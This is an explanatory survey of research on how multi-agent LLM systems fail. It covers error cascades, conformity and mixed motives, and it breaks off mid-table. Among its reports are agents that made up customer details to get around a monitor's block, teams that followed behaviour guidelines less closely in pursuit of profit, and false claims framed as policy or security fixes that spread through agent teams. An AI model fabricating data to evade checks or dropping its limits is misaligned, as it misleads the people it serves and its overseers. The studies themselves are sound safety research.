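# Six ways multi-agent AI systems fail: cascades, communication failures, monoculture collapse, conformity bias, theory of mind gaps and mixed motives

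## What the six failure modes are and where the list comes from

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Companies and governments have begun to build such systems because several agents can divide up a large job, work at the same time and check one another's results. The groups can also fail in ways that tests of each agent alone do not reveal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, named six of these ways: errors that cascade from one agent to the next, breakdowns in communication, the collapse of a "monoculture" of similar agents, bias towards conformity, a poor grasp of what other agents know or intend (a deficient "theory of mind"), and mixed motives. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

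### Agents, and why organisations join them together

An agent of this kind starts with a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it follow instructions, answer questions and write code. On its own, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it in software that gives it tools (a web browser, a database, a program that sends email), keeps some memory of earlier steps, and converts its text into actions. The agent works in a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model plans again.

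The loop separates an agent from ordinary automation. An agent with an invoice to pay might look up the supplier, find that the bank details differ from those on file, and write to the supplier before paying anything. A fixed script would either pay or stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 report, does not count a system as an agent if it lacks the loop, however many language models it contains. Both reports use words such as "plan" and "reason" but note that these describe an agent's outputs and imply nothing about human-like thought.

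Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows. This can happen through direct messages or through shared files. For example, two coding agents that never message each other are still linked if one edits a program that the other reads. The agents can also share a design. If an organisation runs fifty copies of one design, each running copy counts as an agent, with its own instructions and history.

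Linking agents can save effort. If the personnel department has an agent that processes new staff and the IT department has one that opens accounts, the first can send requests straight to the second. Linking agents may also improve the quality of the work. Defra's *Agent swarms*, a trial at the British government's environment department, started from the observation that one agent working through research, drafting and fact-checking in turn cannot cross-check itself. The team expected specialist agents under a central coordinator to produce richer analysis. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists accuracy, time saved and lower memory use among the gains. It also cites a test at the AI company Anthropic in which a team of agents outperformed a single one by 90.2% on research tasks.

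Teams seem to do best where the work splits into independent parts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. One group of 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look, while other agents worked separately, each on an assigned piece of code. In the code that both groups covered, the cost per flaw was about the same, but the groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the team was useful mainly because it found flaws the separate agents missed. When Anthropic asked teams to build a computer game, where each piece depends on the others, coordination became much harder and the games were bad.

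Deliberate teams of agents were still uncommon in mid-2026 among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for the follow-up. Software development was the exception, because coding tools already start extra worker agents for parts of a job. Customer-service systems more often pass a query from one agent to the next with the whole conversation attached. In many of these systems, only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Agents that work for different people in the same organisation can also interact through shared documents and calendars without anyone having planned it.

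### The 2025 report and its scope

Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano wrote the original report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with Australian Government support. Caetano summarised its premise in the announcement by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The report came out on 29 July 2025 and is meant for the people in an organisation who decide whether a planned system is too risky to switch on.

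Reid and colleagues assume a governed setting, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. This excludes open markets, hostile outsiders and agents that belong to business partners. The narrower scope makes the premise more striking where it holds, because an organisation with full control over its agents ought to be in the best position to prevent failures.

They also emphasise unreliability and say much less about deception. In 2025 they thought organisations had more to fear from agents that get things wrong than from agents that mislead people on purpose, though they warned that this could change as models improve. Their analysis mostly leaves out the human members of a team and how bad a given failure would be.

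The four authors had few real cases to draw on, because companies have little wish to publicise such failures, and they knew of no spectacular public one. They therefore relied on laboratory research and illustrated each mode with an invented case. In one plausible example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and a manufacturer buys materials, reschedules its factory and books trucks for ten times the real demand. The authors call the list a selection of the most salient failures and don't claim it is complete. The six modes are best read as hypotheses, some of which researchers have since tested much more thoroughly than others.

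### Four settings

Real systems vary so much that Reid and colleagues describe four simplified arrangements an organisation can compare with its own. The arrangements differ mainly in which agents communicate with each other and which goal each agent has.

The baseline is a single agent that carries out a whole task alone. It is included because every group of agents inherits the weaknesses of its members.

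The next structure has a central orchestrator and specialised delegates. The orchestrator keeps track of the whole task, splits it into parts, assigns each part to a suitable delegate and combines the results. Each delegate communicates only with the orchestrator and generally sees only its own part of the task. If the orchestrator divides the work badly, the mistake affects every delegate, and none of them can see enough to notice it.

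A collaborative swarm has no central coordinator. Its agents share one high-level goal, communicate often with one another, and decide together how to divide the problem and combine their answers. An organisation might use a swarm to diagnose a complicated equipment fault, with each agent contributing different expertise.

The distributed autonomous task force also has no centre, but each agent has its own lasting job. For example, different departments might install one agent for finance, one for personnel and one for IT support. These agents communicate less often than those in a swarm, and one may have to discover that another exists before it can ask for anything. Each agent's goal suits the department that set it but may not suit the organisation, which matters most when the agents share limited resources.

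### The six modes

A cascading reliability failure, or cascade, begins with one agent's mistake. A second agent accepts the output as correct, builds on it and passes the result along, often with larger consequences at each step. Suppose one agent records the 90-day notice period in a supplier's contract as 9 days. A second agent then puts the wrong date in the calendar, and a third sends the cancellation letter 81 days late.

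Reid and colleagues trace the first mistake to four traits of language models:

- Their abilities are uneven in ways that people find hard to predict, so a model that writes expert code may still fumble a basic web page.
- Small changes in the wording of a request can change the answer a great deal.
- They lose track of earlier instructions as a session grows long.
- They choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different result the next time.

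The mistake becomes a cascade when the next agent accepts it without question. The authors argue that agents typically do this, whereas a human colleague might query an odd figure.

In a communication failure, information is lost or changes meaning as it passes between agents. The sender may leave something out or use an ambiguous word. The receiver may ignore the message, forget it, or invent a missing detail instead of asking. For example, an agent that takes catering orders accurately passes on the number of guests but omits a nut allergy, and the kitchen's agent assumes the standard menu.

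The name "monoculture collapse" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of genetically identical plants. Agents that run on the same base model, or on models with similar training, tend to share blind spots and can all fail on the same input. For example, three agents running on one model might check a pharmacy label for a Spanish-speaking patient and all mistake the English word "once" for the Spanish word for eleven, so the label goes out with three approvals. This can happen even if the agents never communicate. The weakness comes from the choice of model, and it does the most harm when an organisation relies on several agents to catch one another's errors.

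Conformity bias, by contrast, arises when agents see each other's answers. An agent gives up its own view because its peers hold a different one, even though it has no new evidence, and its agreement then adds to the pressure on agents that have yet to answer. For example, if three agents estimate a roof repair at $8,000, a fourth that had correctly worked out $20,000 may lower its figure to match. Reid and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person they are talking to at the expense of accuracy. A manager who sees only the four matching estimates can't tell whether conformity or monoculture produced them. To find out, the manager would need the answers the agents gave before they saw anyone else's.

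In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to model what others know, want and will do. Agents that do this badly may duplicate each other's work, fail to share a fact that another agent needs, or act on a wrong guess about what another agent will do next. For example, one agent sees in the calendar that an office building is closed on Friday but doesn't tell the agent booking the furniture movers, which has no access to the calendar. This could also be classed as a communication failure, since the two modes overlap. Communication failure covers anything that goes wrong with a message, while deficient theory of mind concerns an agent's model of another agent. A poor model can cause harm even when no message was due, as when two agents react to the same news at the same moment and neither allows for the other's reaction.

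The last mode, mixed motive dynamics, arises when agents have goals that partly agree and partly conflict. Each agent pursues its own goal sensibly, but the group ends up worse off than it could have been. For example, two customer-support agents, each scored on how quickly it clears its own queue, might keep sending difficult cases to each other while the customers wait. This can happen even when the agents have the same owner, since an organisation can easily give two departments conflicting targets. The 2025 report treats this as the mode in which agents "fail competently". A better model might reduce most of the other failures, which come from unreliable agents, but here it may pursue the wrong target more effectively.

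### Which settings are exposed to which modes

Reid and colleagues marked each combination of setting and mode at one of two levels, exposure or high exposure, or left it blank.

| Failure mode | Single agent | Orchestrator with delegates | Collaborative swarm | Distributed task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | High exposure | High exposure | High exposure | High exposure |
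| Communication failures | – | High exposure | High exposure | High exposure |
| Monoculture collapse | – | High exposure | High exposure | High exposure |
| Conformity bias | – | Exposure | High exposure | High exposure |
| Deficient theory of mind | – | Exposure | High exposure | High exposure |
| Mixed motive dynamics | – | Exposure | Exposure | High exposure |

Exposure rises from left to right, and only the task force has the higher marking for all six modes. The milder markings for the orchestrator are plausible because its delegates get most of their messages from the orchestrator, so they have fewer peers to conform to, and they get their goals from one source. The top left entry, which marks a single agent for cascades, is odd because the report describes a cascade as spreading from one agent to others. The marking makes sense if it refers to the unreliability that starts a cascade,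 which a single agent certainly has.

These expert judgements are not based on measured failure rates, and the authors caution that all the modes are relevant in practice. The table is a reasonable guide to where an organisation should look first, but it doesn't show how often a swarm will fail or whether a particular swarm is more dangerous than a particular task force.

### Failure modes, risks and what is new about groups

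The caution about rates follows from the distinction between failure modes and risks, which Reid and colleagues take from ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. A failure mode is a mechanism by which something could go wrong. A risk also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. Conformity among agents that choose the menu for a staff party is the same failure mode as conformity among agents that rank hospital patients by urgency, but the risks are very different. Because severity depends on the use, the report leaves each organisation to assess it. The 2026 follow-up adds a third term, "risk factor", for a condition that makes failure more likely, and reclassifies monoculture and conformity bias as risk factors.

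The report also separates two effects of putting agents together. Interaction can make an existing failure more or less common, and it can produce failures that a lone agent could not have. Cascades are mostly of the first kind, because they start with an ordinary mistake that a test of the single agent might have caught, which then spreads through the group. Conformity to peers and conflicts between agents' goals are of the second kind, since both need at least two agents. Monoculture has elements of both, because each agent has its blind spot even when it works alone, but only a group can lose the protection of several independent opinions.

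*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that none of the failure modes in the follow-up report is entirely new, but also that entirely new types of failure emerge when agents interact. Both statements can be true because they rely on different comparisons. Most of these failures are familiar from human teams, which also misunderstand instructions and defer to a confident majority, although agents do so faster and on a larger scale. The failures are new compared with those of a single agent. This second comparison matters for testing, because examining one agent alone cannot show how it will behave with other agents. *When AI agents interact*, by the Australian AI Safety Institute, therefore advises evaluating them together as a system.

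### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have mostly studied each failure mode with a different method, and some methods support stronger conclusions than others. To study cascades, they plant an error in one agent's output and follow it through the system. This shows how far an error spreads, but not how often such errors arise in ordinary use. Evidence on communication failures comes largely from logs of finished runs, which people or a language model review to classify what went wrong. The logs record real failures, but the reviewer has to judge afterward what caused them.

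Researchers study monoculture by giving many models the same questions and counting how often two of them make the same mistake, so the agents don't need to interact. In conformity experiments, they typically show a model invented answers from supposed peers and record whether it abandons a correct answer. The most direct tests of theory of mind divide the facts of a problem among several agents, so that the group can find the right answer only if each member recognises what the others are missing.

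Most of the evidence on mixed motives comes from games and simulated markets. Agents share a fishery, negotiate a deal or set prices against one another, and the experimenters compare the outcome with the best one available. Some newer experiments look more like office work. In one Anthropic experiment, three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the other two existed.

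## Theory: why safe agents can make an unsafe system

The premise of the 2025 report is that the safety of each agent does not guarantee the safety of the system. This is easy to prove because one counterexample is enough, but a counterexample does not show how often groups of safe agents fail, and most of them might still be safe.

### Three meanings of "safe alone"

How surprising the premise is depends on what "safe" means for one agent. It could mean any of these:

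- The agent never makes a mistake.
- The agent makes mistakes, but rarely enough for its owner to accept.
- The agent has passed its own tests.

If "safe" means only that an agent has passed its tests, it is almost obvious that safe agents can make an unsafe system, because those tests usually involve no other agents. A booking agent may handle every request its testers wrote and still mishandle a message from another agent.

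The premise is also easy to defend for agents with an acceptable error rate. An owner who accepts a rate has some idea of how much harm each error will do, and connecting the agent to others changes that. Misreading one chart in a thousand may be tolerable when a person reads the report, but much less so when another agent uses the report to order materials. Small error rates also add up along a chain of agents, and when several agents make the same error, a vote among them can fail to correct it.

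A group of agents that never err can't have a cascade, because a cascade starts with a mistake that other agents pass along. Monoculture collapse and conformity bias also mostly disappear, since the first requires a shared weakness and the second does harm mainly when some agent already holds a wrong view. The group can still fail because of mixed motives, and through some failures of communication and theory of mind.

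Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which an agent that manages the grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again. In another example, a retailer's agents receive a forecast that demand for old game consoles will rise steeply. One orders a huge stock, assuming prices will stay the same, while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. The forecast was sound, and each agent's response would have been reasonable if the other had done nothing.

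The premise that each agent is safe is only useful if "safe" describes something an owner can check before connecting the agents. One could object that a perfect agent would have asked what "stable" meant. But if an agent's job includes foreseeing every effect of its actions on the whole system, no agent in a failed system did its job, and the premise is false by definition.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, suggests testing whether a failure depends on the connection between agents by removing that connection and comparing the results. If the failure stays the same, the system inherited it from a single agent. If it becomes rarer or less harmful, interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, interaction was producing it. The method doesn't work for failures such as collusion, which have no meaning without the connection.

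### The proof that safety is non-compositional

A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that safety, defined in a particular way, is not compositional.

Spera describes each agent by its set of capabilities, meaning the things it can do or the information it can get. A list of rules specifies which capabilities together yield another. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the set you get by starting with A and repeatedly adding the result of every rule whose requirements are met, until nothing new appears. Given a list F of forbidden capabilities, A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F.

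The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe even though their union is not. The proof uses only three capabilities (u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f) and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

An anonymous staff survey shows how this could happen in an office. The personnel department's agent can read the answers and the time each one arrived, but not the names. The IT department's agent can read a log of who submitted a form and when, but not the answers. Neither agent alone can produce the forbidden result, a list of who wrote what. If the two departments give their agents a shared folder, either agent can match names to answers by comparing the times.

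Traditional models of such systems would miss this, because they record only links between pairs of capabilities. They draw each capability as a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. In the survey example, an arrow to the forbidden list from either the answers or the log would be false, because neither agent can identify people by itself. But without those arrows, the diagram implies that the two agents can't identify anyone together either. In such a diagram, a group can reach only what some member can reach alone, so a group of safe agents always appears safe. Spera acknowledges that a designer can add an artificial point that stands for "both of these". The designer must first notice, however, that the combination matters.

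### How much the proof establishes

Spera admits that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave like this, and security specialists have known for decades that an intruder can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera applies the point to AI agents and works out how to check for it. Once someone has written down the rules, a computer can check a given team quickly. Knowing the rules is the hard part, since somebody has to realise that times and a log can identify people.

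The theorem proves that unsafe combinations of safe agents exist, but not that they are common. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that the structure behind the counterexample is ordinary. The count doesn't show how often such a step produces a forbidden result, and the tools in a record may all have belonged to one agent. An automatic rule identified most of the cases, and Spera had yet to repeat the count on two further benchmarks. Spera has a commercial interest, as the paper lists a provisional patent on its methods.

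The definition of safety is also narrow, because it covers what agents could do but not whether they would do it or whether their answers are right. The misread sales chart from the 2025 report doesn't fit easily, because the forecasting agent gained no forbidden capability. In Spera's model, adding an agent can only extend what a group can reach, so adding a reviewer that blocks bad actions can never make the group safer, even though such checks are one of the main reasons for having several agents.

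*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) comes closer to actual behaviour. Wu and Gong study sequences of actions in which each step follows the rules known to the agent taking it, but the whole sequence breaks one of the organisation's rules. In their main example, a research department's agent records that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", the codename of a secret project. A marketing agent sees the record and puts the good news in an email to customers. It doesn't know that the name is confidential, because only the research department's files show this.

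Wu and Gong tested eight models on 160 similar cases, giving each agent only the policies its role would normally know. The models broke the rules in between 14% and 98% of the cases. This shows that agents with partial knowledge often fail to stop by themselves, though not how often such situations arise in real offices, because every case contained a violation to avoid. The marketing agent needed more information from its colleagues, so the remedy is the opposite of the one for the survey, which stayed anonymous only as long as the agents shared less.

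In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics to single agents and to teams running on the same model. On average, the teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's behaviour guidelines less closely, partly because agents working on a small part of the job lost track of limits that applied to the whole job. Like Spera's theorem, their conclusion is an existence claim. They claim that realistic cases of this kind occur, but not that every model or team shows the same gap.

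### When safe parts do make a safe whole

Engineers regularly build reliable software from parts they have checked separately. One method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has a contract that guarantees G if the part's surroundings satisfy A. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses such contracts for the individual functions of ordinary programs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example for a language-model agent that handles refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay, and guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

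Contracts allow separate checks on each agent to be combined into a guarantee about the agents together. If the policy service guarantees the valid limits that the refund agent assumes, the pair will not pay an unauthorised refund. Agents can also depend on one another in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by letting each agent rely on all the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. Its agents learn by trial and error and are not language models.

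Assume-guarantee reasoning is consistent with Spera's theorem because it starts from more information. The theorem assumes only that each agent is safe alone, while a contract also specifies what each agent may expect from the others. In the survey example, the personnel agent could guarantee to remove the arrival times before sharing any answers. The IT agent could then keep its log without creating the dangerous combination.

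The method works only if someone states the assumptions correctly and the assumptions hold. Language-model agents make both difficult. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language with valid grammar 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A contract produced this way could pass every formal check and still contain the wrong rule. People can write contracts themselves, but they may miss an assumption, such as that two agents understand "stable" the same way.

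Even a well-written contract may not hold, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. *Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. If three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For example, if each guarantee holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold with a probability of at least 97%, whether or not their failures are independent.

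The probabilities are hard to measure. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, which rules out the simplest statistical methods, and anyone who replaces the model has to measure the probabilities again. The design also covers only a single agent. Bensalem and colleagues consider extending it to several agents the most important next step, because their checks don't cover what agents tell one another. Dantas and colleagues likewise list contracts between agents as an open problem.

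The most promising approach is to let ordinary software enforce the contract. A program can watch an agent's tool calls and stop a refund that exceeds the limit, or delete the arrival times from the survey before any agent sees them. But blocking can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many agents made up customer details to get around the block and became stuck.

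Language-model agents can therefore best meet the condition where a program can check it, as with payment limits, permissions and data fields. No comparable guarantee exists yet for contracts about what a message means or whether a judgement is sound.

### Whether the pattern of connections decides safety

Spera's model pools the capabilities of a team, so it makes no difference which agent speaks first or makes the final decision. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such arrangements matter most, and that safety depends on how agents are connected rather than on the size of the models or how well developers have trained them to behave.

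Their evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents running on the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, they assessed each application in turn, each seeing the earlier opinions, and the last agent made the decision. The experimenters changed only the order of the agents. In another arrangement, the four worked separately and a fifth agent, the judge, combined their views. In the table below, "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

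| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Approval rate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | – |

The applicants, instructions and models stayed the same, so the differences between orders are good evidence that the connections between agents matter. A bank would miss these differences if it tested each agent alone or tested the team in only one order. But some effect of order is unsurprising, because the experimenters gave the agents different priorities and let the last one decide.

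The stronger claim, that model size and training don't decide safety, does not follow, because an experiment that holds the agents fixed can't show that better agents wouldn't help. The results did change when the model changed. The gap between the best and worst orders shrank from 59 percentage points in the small model to about 21 in the large ones, although Bajaj and colleagues write that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale. With a judge, the small model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of the rest, so its decisions were almost useless to a lender. The larger Llama model approved 75% of the weakest applicants and 90% of the strongest.

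Bajaj and colleagues have better support for a narrower worry about large models. In the sequences, agents on large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while agents on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. They interpret this as later agents deferring to the first, but agents that share a model may also agree because they reason alike.

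Whether or not the stronger claim holds, they advise developers to test a team in different orders and with different ways of combining its answers before using it for important decisions. Four agents in a line have 24 possible orders, which is manageable, but eight have 40,320, so testers of larger teams would have to choose a sample.

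## Fault-injection experiments: how one agent's error spreads

Fault-injection experiments suit the study of cascades because researchers plant the error themselves and so know exactly where it began. Otherwise, an error's origin is often hard to work out from a finished run.

### How a cascade builds up

The supply-chain example that Reid and colleagues gave in 2025 shows the steps, starting with an agent whose abilities are uneven. The forecasting agent predicts seasonal trends well and picks up subtle patterns in demand, so a manager has little reason to check whether it can read a bar chart. But it misreads 10.5K units as 105K.

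The procurement agent takes the forecast of 105,000 units as given. It correctly calculates the materials needed for the wrong quantity and pays extra for fast delivery. The production agent then receives the forecast along with confirmation that the materials are coming. The two agree only because both are based on the same misread bar. The production agent moves workers off other products and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

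Every agent after the first does its job properly, given what it received. The mistake also becomes harder to reverse at each step, because a correction now conflicts with purchase orders and a factory schedule as well as a forecast.

Any of the later agents could have stopped the cascade. The procurement and production agents could have compared the order with past ones and flagged the tenfold jump, and the logistics agent could have compared the shipment with the most the factory can produce. To test whether agents make such checks, Reid and colleagues suggest planting the "105K" error in a simulated company and adding up what it costs. They would also measure how long a human manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart.

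### The arithmetic of a chain

A short calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose an agent that receives correct input makes an error with probability e, and an agent that receives a wrong input corrects it with probability c. If pₙ is the probability that the output of the nth agent is wrong, then

pₙ = (1 − c) · pₙ₋₁ + e · (1 − pₙ₋₁), with p₀ = 0.

The first term covers errors that the agent inherits and fails to catch, and the second covers new errors. The table shows the results when each agent adds an error 2% of the time.

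| Inherited errors each agent catches | Wrong after 10 agents | Wrong after 50 agents | Limit for a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 63.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 14.7% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If agents don't correct inherited errors, the chance that a ten-agent run ends up wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Correction makes the risk level off at e/(e + c), however long the chain becomes, where e is each agent's own error rate and c is the share of inherited errors it catches. Correction can therefore reduce errors more than making each agent more accurate. Halving each agent's own error rate to 1% would still leave 9.6% of ten-agent runs wrong without correction, while keeping it at 2% and catching half of the inherited errors leaves only 3.8% wrong.

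The formula assumes that an agent's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on what the error is, but agents that share a model may miss exactly the errors their predecessors make. It also assumes that this chance stays constant along the chain, although later agents see more work that fits the mistake. It treats every output as either right or wrong, so misreading 10.5K as 10.6K counts the same as misreading it as 105K. The formula describes a single line of agents, whereas in many systems an agent receives output from several others.

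### One planted error in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks (software packages for connecting agents). The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the standing instructions of the first or central agent and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

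In five of the frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89.2% on average. Each team included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the spread. One likely reason is that they had nothing to compare the notice with. A reviewer can spot faulty code by reading it, but can't tell from the text of a notice that it is out of date.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks that route all work through a central agent, an error planted in that agent infected the whole team. When Xie and colleagues planted it in a worker instead, the infection rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An organisation with a central orchestrator therefore has most to gain from checking that agent's messages.

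The wording of a false claim also affected whether it spread. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim into ordinary messages and checked whether it appeared in the team's finished work. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely did, although it appeared in 46.7% of runs for one combination of framework and task. When they presented it as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it appeared in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

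The agents in the first test therefore believed the notice because it had the authority of standing instructions, and would not have believed just any message. An honest mistake has no such label, but other agents can trust it because of the role of the agent that made it, as when a procurement agent receives a wrong number from the agent responsible for forecasts. The experiments don't show how readily agents would accept such a mistake.

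Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. In their test, teams corrected at step 2 had already produced 1.0 "polluted rounds" of work, compared with 2.9 for teams corrected at step 4 and 3.9 for those corrected at step 6. But this measure counts the bad work done before the correction, so it is bound to rise with delay. It shows that a later correction leaves more to clean up, but doesn't establish that agents resist it more strongly.

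To explain the speed of the spread, they borrow a model from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error at step t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))].

Here β is the chance that a message from an agent holding the error passes it on, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error, and the product runs over all the agents whose messages agent i reads. If β is 0.5, an agent that reads a message from one agent holding the error has a 50% chance of adopting it, and an agent that reads messages from two has a 75% chance. Agents that all read one another's messages therefore repeatedly expose each other to the same error.

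The model fitted the average spread well in a calibration test with five agents. The estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, which suggests that agents almost never drop an error. However, the "error" in this test was a meaningless codeword, so the agents had no reason to drop it.

Xie and colleagues use the model to derive a warning rule: a small error should start to grow if β · ρ(A) > δ. The quantity ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections between agents feed back on one another. It is 2 for a central agent exchanging messages with four workers and 4 for five agents that all read each other. It is 0 for a one-way chain such as the supply chain, so the rule would give no warning there, yet the codeword reached about 92% of the agents in a one-way chain. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

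### Predicting spread from each agent's responses

The damage from a planted error can depend on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a debate and a vote, on questions that require facts from several documents. When they put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

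The second result looks very different from the near-total spread in Xie and colleagues' first test. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, since an agent can repeat an error without making the team's final answer wrong. The other agents' access to evidence probably matters too. In Yu and colleagues' single-agent test, the planted error did not change the material supplied to the rest of the team. The procurement agent in the supply chain lacked that advantage because it worked from the forecast, not the chart.

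Yu and colleagues then measured each agent's response to an error to try to predict how far the error would spread. They ran every question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and used another language model to score how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. If three agents in a line pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of the difference in their inputs, the final output should differ by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the original difference.

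The full method, REPA, tracks four kinds of error at once: factual mistakes, invented content, unfaithfulness to a source and irrelevance. For each agent, it estimates two tables of numbers, A and M:

- input difference = A · f
- output difference = M · (input difference)

The list f contains the differences in everything that reaches the agent. A combines these differences into one input, and M describes how the agent's processing weakens, strengthens or converts them. For example, a factual mistake in the input may come out as invented content. REPA applies these steps to each agent in the order they run and adds the contributions where several paths meet.

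The predictions ranked the test conditions from least to most affected almost correctly. Their average rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Direct regression, which uses the planted difference to predict the final one and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. This is good evidence that knowing how each agent responds helps predict what the system will do.

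REPA predicted the size of the effect much less well, with an average error of about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. An organisation could use the method to decide which arrangement or agent to examine first, but it shouldn't treat the scores as forecasts of damage. Yu and colleagues note that the scores measure responses to injected errors, not probabilities of failure.

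### Errors that arise naturally

The same limit applies to every experiment with planted errors. The chance that a run contains a cascade is the chance that an error occurs multiplied by the chance that it then spreads, and planting an error sets the first probability to 100%. Over 10,000 runs, an error that occurs once and always spreads causes one cascade, while an error that occurs in 500 runs and spreads a tenth of the time causes 50.

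Planted errors are also an uncertain guide to how often ordinary mistakes survive. Researchers choose what to plant, and the effect of wording in Xie and colleagues' tests shows how much that choice matters. Natural errors tend to occur on difficult inputs, which later agents may also handle poorly. To measure how often these errors survive, researchers have to let agents make their own mistakes.

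*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) did this with 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school-exam subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answer at each stage with the correct one.

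Planners were wrong between 0.8% and 40.5% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. The scoring somewhat favours this conclusion, because a question that all three agents get wrong counts as the planner's error, even if no other available planner would have done better.

Barrak reports that executors repaired errors at rates of 1.3% to 10.0% and critics at 2.7% to 5.2%. These agents turned correct answers into wrong ones 0.25% to 1.9% of the time. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues cite the study as showing that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. But the repair rates appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that the planner answered correctly, so they would understate how often agents repaired the errors they received. Comparing error rates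 at the start and end of the chain is more informative. The table covers chains that began with GPT-4o and, for comparison, Gemini working alone.

| Questions | GPT-4o planner wrong | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in all roles | Final answer wrong, Claude executor and Gemini critic | Gemini alone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
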